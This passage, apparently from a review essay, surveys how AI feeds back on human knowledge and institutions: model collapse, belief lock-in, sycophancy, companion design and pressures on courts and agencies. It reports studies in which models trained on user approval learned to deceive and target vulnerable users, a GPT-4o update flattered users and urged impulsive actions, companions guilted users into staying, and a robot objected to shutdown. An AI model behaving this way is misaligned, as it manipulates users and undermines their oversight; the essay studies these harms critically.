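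*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less reassuring result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting steadily worse. Part of the disagreement over model collapse arises because people use the term for both outcomes.

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) tested intermediate cases by retraining on web text for ten generations, with between 10% and 90% of it synthetic. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. The results fit the equation

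log perplexity = starting level + 0.181 × generation × (synthetic share)²

After ten generations, this implies that perplexity would rise by about 2% if 10% of the text is synthetic and 57% if half is. If 90% is synthetic, perplexity would be more than four times as high. The equation fits the data well, but it assumes that perplexity keeps rising at the same rate for any given share of synthetic text, so it can't show whether the damage would eventually level off.

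For comparison, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. If the equation held for such a mixture, the decline would be slow. But AI's share could rise, especially if people wrote less as incentives to produce original work fell.

Developers can also choose what they train on. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions, selects some and has a strong, verified source answer them. The method keeps all the earlier verified data and starts each round from the same base model, so errors in one version don't pass directly to the next. Checking answers adds information that the model didn't have. Checking is easier in mathematics or programming than in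 history or politics, where no automatic test can detect whether an account has left out an unusual but important view.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. A model can keep getting better at predicting text while its users converge on a false belief.

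In one mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person gets a new, imperfect measurement and tells an AI system their current estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and they count the same evidence again.

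Whether this leads to lock-in depends on trust:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust level of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both trust levels are above 0.1. Beyond the threshold, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while real measurements arrive at a steady rate, so each new measurement counts for less than the one before.

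Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to cross in a population of millions than it looks. The model leaves out fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users, both of which could also prevent lock-in.

The team also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with opinions taken from an online debate forum. An "authority", played by the same model, summarized their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged toward one end of the scale. Because one model played every part and received no new evidence, the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but is only weak evidence about people.

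Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, which fits the hypothesis if newer versions have learned from more recent users.

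A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users. All six estimates pointed toward lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The messages also measure belief only indirectly, because someone who starts asking a chatbot about fewer moral questions may have found a different use for it without changing their mind.

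### When distortion fades and when it grows

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, reduce the loop to two quantities: the average distortion in what people believe and the distortion in what AI systems produce, where distortion means distance from the truth. An illustration with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Call the human distortion h and the AI distortion a, and let h′ and a′ be their values in the next round:

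h′ = 0.7h + 0.2a

a′ = 0.5h + 0.4a

Suppose that in each round, people keep 70% of their own distortion and take on 20% of the AI's, while the next AI system takes on 50% of the people's distortion and keeps 40% of its predecessor's. If both start at 10, both fall by 10% each round, to 9 and then 8.1.

The multiplier, 0.9, is the largest eigenvalue of the four coefficients. Its general name is the spectral radius, and it determines the long-run result. Below 1, distortion dies out, and above 1, it grows. In this case it is the larger solution of

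λ² − (0.7 + 0.4)λ + (0.7 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0

Now suppose that people rely more on AI and take on 40% of its distortion instead of 20%. The largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.02, so distortion eventually grows by about 2% a round and doubles roughly every 32 rounds. Yet each part is stable on its own, since human distortion would shrink by 30% a round without the AI, and the AI's would shrink by 60% a round without people.

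Growth begins when the product of the two links between people and AI exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The product of the links is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in the second. With one link fixed at 0.5, the tipping point for the other is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36. Raising that link from 0.2 to 0.35 would only slow the recovery, but raising it above 0.36 would reverse it.

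Bos and Bosi build their coefficients from features of society:

h′ = mh + ba, where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

a′ = (1 − γ)h + γa

People get a share μ of their information from AI, and social networks amplify distortion with strength α. People remove a share δ of the distortion by checking or forgetting, and regulators filter out a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone. Retraining gives older data a weight of γ. Unlike in the illustration, the AI's two coefficients add up to 1, so γ cancels out of the tipping point and distortion grows whenever m + b is greater than 1.

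Retraining less often therefore can't stabilize an unstable system in this model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), however, slower updating does help. An AI system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs cannot reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, while a slower one can. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues examine how close beliefs come to the best achievable ones, and Bos and Bosi examine whether errors die out, so advice on retraining depends on which of these a regulator cares about.

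Bos and Bosi's equations don't support their further conclusion that, in a society that would be stable without AI, heavier use of AI calls for more filtering. Stability without AI means that α(1 − δ) is below 1. In that case m is less than 1 − μ and b is less than μ, so m + b is below 1 however much people use AI, even with no filtering. The required filtering given by their formula rises with AI use but stays below zero.

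Bos and Bosi later add the possibility that AI could still destabilize such a society by making people check less. Suppose α is 1.1 and people get 30% of their information, unfiltered, from AI. If people remove 15% of distortion each round, m + b is 0.91 and errors fade, but if they remove only 5%, m + b is 1.02 and errors grow. Over-reliance may therefore matter more to stability than the amount of AI-generated text.

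In the model, when people mostly talk to others like themselves, distortion fades more slowly within groups, but the tipping point beyond which it never fades stays the same. A regulator concerned with the next election might still want stronger filtering in a divided society, because errors that take ten years to fade could do damage within the first year.

All of this is theory, without measured values for any real society. The equations are approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can show whether a small error will start to grow, but not how large it will become.

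### Sameness, fragmentation or both

Much of this research predicts that people will become more alike, but some predicts that they will diverge. Marchal and colleagues list both as risks. If most people rely on AI agents with similar training data and objectives, everyone may come to frame problems the same way. If agents adapt closely to each user, people may end up in "epistemic silos" where they seldom encounter unfamiliar views. Sycophancy could add to this by confirming different beliefs for different users.

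The effects of a feedback loop probably depend partly on who shares it. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing a model replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Smaller loops can also help, though. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, local AI systems, trained on nearby or topic-specific data, reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one topic or dimension. A local system that draws on many people's knowledge of one subject differs greatly from a personal one that mostly repeats a user's own opinions.

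Contact with other people may also help preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarized in mixed networks.

A feedback loop can produce sameness and fragmentation at the same time. Suppose four people hold views at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a loop moves the first two to 25 and the other two to 75. The number of distinct views, one measure of diversity, falls from four to two, but the variance, a standard measure of spread, rises from 500 to 625. A researcher using only one of these measures would miss the other change.

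Researchers would need to measure differences within and between groups over time to tell the outcomes apart. The diversity measure that Qiu and colleagues used averages over pairs of concepts from all users, so it can't separate differences within groups from differences between them. Researchers would also need samples of what people write and believe without AI, since similar texts from one chatbot don't show that its users think alike.

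Showing that a loop caused the change would take an experiment. An AI company could randomly assign some users to a model retrained on recent conversations and others to a model not trained on them, then compare the groups over several updates. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tests whether having more than one source of suggestions keeps a group's ideas more varied, by comparing people writing with no AI, with one general assistant and with two specialized ones.

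## How system design and interfaces produce harm

A chatbot's feedback loop collects its data mostly through the interface, which shows people the model's output and records what they do next. A choice about a button or a default setting can therefore affect both the user and later versions of the model.

### From a thumbs-up to a sycophantic chatbot

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they score highly on a set of reward signals. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

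Before updating ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought that version felt wrong, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the user data. It released the update and withdrew it within days, after public complaints. The chief executive said the version it restored was also too sycophantic.

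People's ratings of earlier versions had already shaped this one, and ratings of this more flattering version could have made the next one more flattering still. Experiments support the link between flattery and approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than other replies.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied feedback more directly by training models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Real people may be harder to read than simulated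 ones, but companies usually test average approval, which would hardly reveal such a pattern.

### The DECAI model

Many audits examine an AI model's outputs but not the interface through which people see them. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) proposes Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI), a conceptual model that includes the interface. Its components come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems such as home heating.

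| Part | Home heating | DECAI | A video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Thermostat | AI system | Recommendation algorithm |
| Actuator | Heater | The part of the interface that presents output | Autoplaying videos |
| Process | Room temperature | User | A young viewer |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The part of the interface that records responses | Watch time, likes, a "not interested" button |

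Three equations describe one trip around the loop:

output shown = f_O(O, A(d₁))

response recorded = f_I(I, A(d₂))

next output = f_AI(O, α × response recorded)

O is what the AI system produces and I is the user's response. The design features d₁ and d₂ affect what the user sees and what the system records. A is a feature's "affordance", meaning the action it invites or hinders and how strongly, on a scale from demanding the action to refusing it. The coefficient α determines how much the recorded response changes the next output.

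Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia apply the model to young people who see harmful mental health content in a video feed. An analyst would work through five stages:

1. **The user's condition.** Young viewers may be sensitive to social approval and know little about the subject.
2. **The features and their affordances.** Autoplay encourages longer viewing. On TikTok, people had to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find the "not interested" button, which discouraged them from using it.
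3. **The effect on the user.** Viewers who can't find the button keep watching, and the system treats their watch time as interest.
4. **Change over time.** The feature's pull may grow stronger, or viewers may eventually go looking for the button.
5. **The frequency of updates.** A feed that adapts after every video could go wrong faster than one that adapts weekly, but usually only the developer knows the schedule.

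Suppose a viewer watches ten videos about dieting and wishes four of them had never appeared. If the button for marking disinterest is visible, the system might record six signs of interest and four of disinterest, but if the button is hidden, it records ten signs of interest. This is a hypothesis that a company could test by moving the button for a random half of its users.

A visible button would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were easy to find and probably recorded approval accurately, but approval was a poor guide to what was good for people. DECAI assumes that the system's objective is to minimize harm to the user. That is a reasonable standard for an auditor, but it may not describe what a company trains its system to do. DECAI also covers only one person and one AI system, so harm to other people has to be accounted for separately.

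### What each interface feature does

DECAI, which is based on a review of 27 articles, covers four kinds of harmful design: manipulative patterns (often called "dark patterns"), human-like cues, misleading or missing explanations, and a lack of friction. It classifies designs by their effects, whatever the designer intended. Only about a quarter of the articles discussed long-term effects, mostly in passing.

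Human-like cues include names, typing indicators and expressions of feeling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human. Misplaced trust is a common worry in this field, and *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of it covered here. In that study, 2,400 people in six countries talked with versions of GPT-4o that differed in their cues. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed warmth. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent or competent. It did not raise trust everywhere, and a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

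Weeks of exposure may have different effects from single conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomized trials in which 3,534 people used models that were relationship-seeking to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking models less but showed more signs of attachment. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking models, which a rule against only the most extreme designs would miss.

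Confident wording can lead people to accept answers without checking them. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, classes over-reliance as a harm of both design and models, and attributes it to interfaces that feel confident or have easily missed disclaimers. The experimental support is indirect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered their adviser objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

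Microsoft also warns that people can't properly evaluate an answer if the interface doesn't show its sources. But showing sources isn't enough if nobody checks them, as with the invented cases in Incident 615.

Defaults matter most when the alternative is hard to find. In one study that Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia reviewed, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chats out of training data had to give up their chat history or find an opt-out request hidden in a help page. None of the participants found it. ChatGPT's default personality reached even more people, with hundreds of millions using it every day.

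Memory could strengthen attachment by making separate conversations feel like one relationship. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that the harm lies in how such a relationship develops, even if every reply is unobjectionable. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites earlier work in which interactions were more personal and supportive when chatbots referred to past conversations.

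A chatbot doesn't need memory to make people feel increasingly understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Participants felt more understood over time, even though the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so in general.

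Other features prolong conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues in which popular companion apps commonly replied to users' goodbyes with appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language implying that the user could not leave without permission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to bring it up.

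It is also unclear whether heavy chatbot use causes harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Voice mode made no difference to their well-being, but those who used the chatbot most had the worst outcomes on average. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the same trial and reports that heavier use was voluntary and associated with greater loneliness and emotional dependence. This association may arise because lonely people use chatbots more. In a study of adolescents that *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* cites, mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

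### How one trait can cause several harms

Knox and colleagues classify AI companions by trait instead of by feature or harm. They count any AI system that provides companionship as an AI companion, whether or not its designers intended that role. Their taxonomy links each of 18 traits to possible causes and harms, and describes four of the traits in detail.

One of the four is high attachment anxiety, which makes a companion needy or jealous. A Replika user, for example, reported that a companion "prefers I don't date anyone else but him". The trait could come from training for engagement, from jealous characters in the training data, or from users who choose such characters. It could then lead to several harms:

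- The user goes out less to avoid complaints and so loses some autonomy.
- Constantly reassuring the companion causes stress.
- Friends and partners see less of the user, although they have never used the product.
- If many people have such companions, people in general influence one another less and AI systems influence them more.

Another trait, a tendency to arouse protective feelings, could endanger people with no connection to the user. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which sympathy for a system leads people to refuse to turn it off even though they believe it is dangerous. In an experiment they cite, participants were more likely to leave a robot on if it fearfully objected to being turned off. That robot was harmless, and people might act differently if they thought lives were at risk.

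The links in this taxonomy are hypotheses drawn from incidents, expert discussion and even science fiction. Its test for harm is also demanding, because a companion counts as harmful if the user is worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person could be happier with a jealous companion than with none, and the jealousy would still count as harmful.

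Some evidence on sycophancy concerns harm to non-users, which Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (*Affective AI Safety*, 2026) treat as a separate level in their taxonomy of emotional harms. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants wrote a letter to the other person in a conflict. Of those given non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. Sycophantic advice can therefore harm the other person, who never spoke to the chatbot, by making an apology less likely.

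The evidence that AI companions displace other people is weaker. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a chatbot can gradually take the place of therapy and friendships. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral one, but they spent about as much time with others. Three weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse.

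Knox and colleagues' diagram runs only from causes to harms, so it leaves out the possibility that isolation leads to heavier use. DECAI includes this feedback loop but leaves out the user's friends. By combining the two, an analyst could ask whether a user turns to the companion even more when a friend stops calling.

### Testing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to change what the model learns from. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because participants in the three-week experiment consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others, so measuring satisfaction over a longer period would still have favored it.

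Experiments have also tested changes to how a chatbot replies and how the interface presents the reply:

| Change | Source | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling advice as AI-written instead of human | *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 801 people | No significant change in how far sycophancy swayed people's judgment | People rated the advice 0.64 points lower in quality and trusted it less |
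| A neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one | The same research, 804 people | No significant change in people's judgment | Little effect on ratings of the advice |
| A neutral chatbot instead of a sycophantic one | Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, three weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions of 5.70 instead of 5.51 out of 7 | People felt less understood by the chatbot and found it less helpful |

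The label made people more skeptical but didn't protect them, so disclosure rules alone may do little about sycophancy. Changing the content of the replies worked better, though the benefit was small and people liked those replies less. Letting people choose their chatbot may undo this benefit. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over a neutral one and one that challenged them.

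Over-reliance calls for other remedies, such as asking people to think before they see an answer, showing how uncertain the model is, or adding steps that slow people down. Microsoft recommends prompts that make people review an answer before using it. The tutoring version of GPT-4 in Bastani and colleagues' school trial worked on a similar principle and largely prevented the loss of learning.

Friction takes users' time even when an answer is correct. Suppose users would wrongly accept 18 errors in 1,000 answers, and spending an extra minute on each answer would halve that number. They would spend almost 17 hours to avoid nine errors, or nearly two hours per error. That is worthwhile if each error costs $10,000, but few people would accept it for restaurant recommendations.

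An uncertainty display could reduce the time that friction adds. If the interface required the extra minute only for the 100 answers with the highest model uncertainty, and this still prevented six of the nine errors, each prevented error would take about 17 extra minutes. But this works only if the model's uncertainty is higher for the answers it gets wrong. Otherwise the display would direct people's attention to answers that don't need it and make them less careful with the rest.

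Remedies can also drive people away. Xu and colleagues argue that people who can't get emotional support from a restricted chatbot will move to less regulated ones, and that some isolated users would lose real help. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By November, OpenAI let customers choose a "friendly" personality.

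## How AI changes the working of public institutions

Courts and agencies have to deal with what people write using every company's chatbot, while each company can redesign only its own. In their March 2026 working draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a public institution as a cycle with three stages. In the input stage, people vote, comment, sue, protest or apply for something. In the processing stage, officials sort and weigh these inputs and reach a decision. In the feedback stage, officials announce and explain the decision, and people use the explanation to challenge it or work out what to ask for next.

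The stages also have to connect. An agency that collected thoughtful comments and published clear rules would still be failing if the comments never affected the rules. The draft describes seven failure modes, or ways AI could weaken a stage or cut it off from the next. It doesn't claim that institutions worked well before AI, since organized and wealthy groups already had more influence than others.

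### Opinions before they reach an institution

In belief homogenization, many people form and word their opinions with help from a few similar models. Institutions then receive fewer ways of describing a problem, and officials may mistake agreement caused by the models for agreement based on evidence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments on homogenization and a 2023 study in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved toward its view. They argue that a chatbot's slant is harder to correct than a newspaper's because conversations with chatbots are private, while rivals can read and criticize a newspaper.

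*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) looked for slant in AI models by having them comment on proposed US federal rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what people had written. Most models agreed most often with government bodies (up to 68% of their claims) and least often with labor unions (as little as 26%), and asking a model to adopt a persona didn't remove the skew. A union member who tells a chatbot what to argue would presumably get a better result, so the finding matters more for people who ask a chatbot what to think of a rule.

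In belief reinforcement, a chatbot that remembers and flatters its users strengthens the views they already hold, so public debate changes fewer minds. The draft cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal details about its debate opponents, had more than 80% higher odds of increasing their agreement than human debaters did. But that experiment tested persuasion, not the reinforcement of existing views, and personalization added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that a typical chatbot brought people's choices closer together. There is therefore little evidence for this failure mode, although few experiments have followed people who use the same chatbot for months.

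### Congestion and the loss of a signal

Congested bureaucracy occurs when AI lets people send agencies more than staff can handle. Writing an appeal takes time and effort, which keeps the number of appeals within what staff can read. AI removes much of that effort, but agencies often have a legal duty to process everything they receive. Each person gains by sending more, which slows the process for everyone.

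In the draft's main example, which doesn't involve AI, activists requested so many public records after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The example shows that a flood of lawful requests can disrupt an office, but not that AI has made such floods more common. The 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected are more relevant evidence.

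A public consultation flooded with comments can mislead officials even if they have time to read them all. Suppose that 1,000 people comment on a proposed rule and 200 of them know the subject well. Without AI, 160 of those 200 write polished comments, and so do 80 of the other 800. Officials read the 240 polished comments closely and skim the rest. Polish is a useful sign of knowledge here, because two-thirds of the polished comments come from people who know the subject well.

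Suppose also that three-quarters of the knowledgeable people support the rule and three-quarters of the others oppose it. Of the 240 polished comments, 140 are in favor and 100 against. Then everyone starts using AI, and all 1,000 comments are polished, with 350 in favor and 650 against. Nobody has changed their mind, but officials who still treat polish as a sign of knowledge will believe that informed opinion has turned against the rule.

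Whether this is a misreading depends on the purpose of the consultation. As a measure of popularity, 650 to 350 is more accurate than the old count. But US agencies ask for "data, views, or arguments", not votes, so they need to know which comments contain information. Officials who stop treating polished writing as a sign of information have to read all 1,000 comments closely. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours instead of 40. They also find the 40 knowledgeable people whose badly written comments they used to skim.

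Researchers have measured the loss of this signal in other settings. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those that a detector classed as AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 conference submissions showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and scientists who use AI may differ from those who don't. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports a similar change on a jobs platform, where applicants who put in more effort used to send employers a stronger signal, but among those using the platform's AI writing tool, more effort was associated with a weaker one.

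Public comments may keep more of their value if officials look for specific evidence instead of polished writing. Spangher and colleagues found that models criticized rules in general terms and offered fewer citations and less personal experience than people did. That test could work at least until commenters learn to get specific evidence from models too.

The harm from misreading comments also depends on how much comments influence rules. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies later changed or added, and found that the final rule adopted the wording of 11% of the comments on changed provisions and 26% of those on new ones. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes a study of 854 rules that suggests comments have less influence, since agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

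It is hard to prove that a large number of comments changed a particular decision. The suspicious emails to Southern California's air quality agency concerned a plan to phase out gas appliances. Government Technology reports that CiviClick, a company selling an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, generated more than 20,000 of the opposing comments. According to Canary Media, the board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, so two members changing their votes would have reversed the result. But board members who opposed the plan gave other reasons. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, they cite a cost of $7 billion and credit "an effort to educate the public", which may or may not include the emails.

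Other agencies may be unprepared for similar campaigns. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Treasury and the tax agency "risk not being prepared to address voluminous public comments", as quoted in CFO Brew. A 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

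### Courts and peer review under load

US federal courts can't simply stop accepting cases, so they are a useful place to look for overload. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that people represented themselves in 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal 2025, up from a long-run average of about 11%. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above its pre-AI average. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, a detector found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

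Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in self-represented filings, which it says began in 2021. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back the enforcement that had protected people who can't afford to sue. The response also objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for their detector didn't include legal text.

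*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) answers part of this objection by comparing non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends, so a continuing trend is an unlikely explanation. But debt and weaker consumer protection also affect people outside prison more than prisoners, so the comparison can't separate their effects from AI's.

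Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more non-prisoner cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while the total number of cases rose by only 3%. Any serious overload of the courts must therefore come from more work per case, and judges do have to give people without lawyers more help. Among complaints drafted without a court form, those with signs of AI writing contained more legal citations, yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The cases with signs of AI writing also tended to end at an earlier stage, so the average AI-assisted case may take less of a court's time than the rise in docket entries suggests.

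Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues predict that overloaded institutions will restrict access, mostly at the expense of people with few resources. Scientific conferences have begun to do so. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. Growth in the field must explain some of that increase. For 2027, another conference, ICLR, will limit authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

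In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR's rule saved only about 4% of reviewers' hours. Newcomers made up 29% of the authors but led 76% of the papers that the rule blocked, even though their papers were about as good as everyone else's. The small saving is the more informative result, because the simulation treats a past acceptance as the only way to qualify and so was bound to show a burden on newcomers.

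### Claims and decisions that are hard to check

In an epistemic flood, plausible text, audio and video become easy to make but remain slow to verify, which overloads the people who have to establish what happened. Corrections may then come too late to guide a vote or a response to a crisis. The draft's main example is a set of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary. Investigators in several states then had to trace the source. Another example is a crude fake video from 2022 of Ukraine's president calling for surrender, which the government had to refute during the first weeks of the invasion.

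Both cases show that responding to a fake takes work, but neither shows that many people went on believing it. The Ukrainian video also predates widely available AI generators, as the paper acknowledges. Preparation can reduce the work of responding. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies published accurate and often funny replies within minutes of spotting a hoax.

The fifth failure mode, unauditable authority, affects the feedback stage. A court can question an official under oath about why they refused someone a benefit, but three obstacles together make an AI system's decision harder to examine. The system's explanation may not describe how it reached the decision, it may make too many decisions for anyone to review individually, and trade secrets or contracts may keep investigators from examining it. For the first obstacle, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing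 that the reasoning a model displays doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They support the other two mainly by argument.

Some US agencies already use AI to process public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to categorize comments. The law requires agencies to make reasoned decisions, which is hard to show if nobody can explain how the system sorted the comments. Sorting comments is a much smaller role than writing the rule, though, and officials could check a sample by hand.

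Peer review shows the difference between hidden and open use of AI. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. An author who received one couldn't tell whether the assigned reviewer had read the paper. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a conference that gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human reviews, and let authors respond to all the reviews.

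### Dependence on AI companies

In normative centralization, a public institution adopts a developer's values along with its model, which can happen even when the model works as intended. The developer decides which subjects the model will discuss and which requests it will refuse, and a government that buys the model applies those choices in its own offices without legislative approval.

The draft relies mostly on comparisons with other infrastructure that a few countries control, such as the SWIFT payment messaging network. It also cites a 2026 dispute in which President Trump ordered the US government to stop using the AI company Anthropic. That case supports both sides, because the company's limits became a government concern, but the government was able to stop using the company. A small country with only one affordable supplier would find that harder. It could instead adapt a model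 with downloadable weights, though someone would still have to decide whose values to build into it.

Power concentration, the last failure mode, affects the whole cycle. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. If AI replaces much of what citizens provide, citizens have less to withhold, and governments depend more on whoever controls the AI. This argument is similar to the theory of gradual disempowerment.

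Historically, states that rely on oil revenue have tended to be less accountable than those that tax their populations broadly. The comparison with AI is imperfect because many oil states collect the revenue directly, whereas income from AI would go first to companies that a government would have to tax. The problem might then be a government that answers to a few large taxpayers, rather than one that answers to nobody.

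### What better alignment would change

Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, for example to be helpful, honest and harmless. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues divide the failure modes by how they relate to it:

| Relation to alignment | Failure modes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
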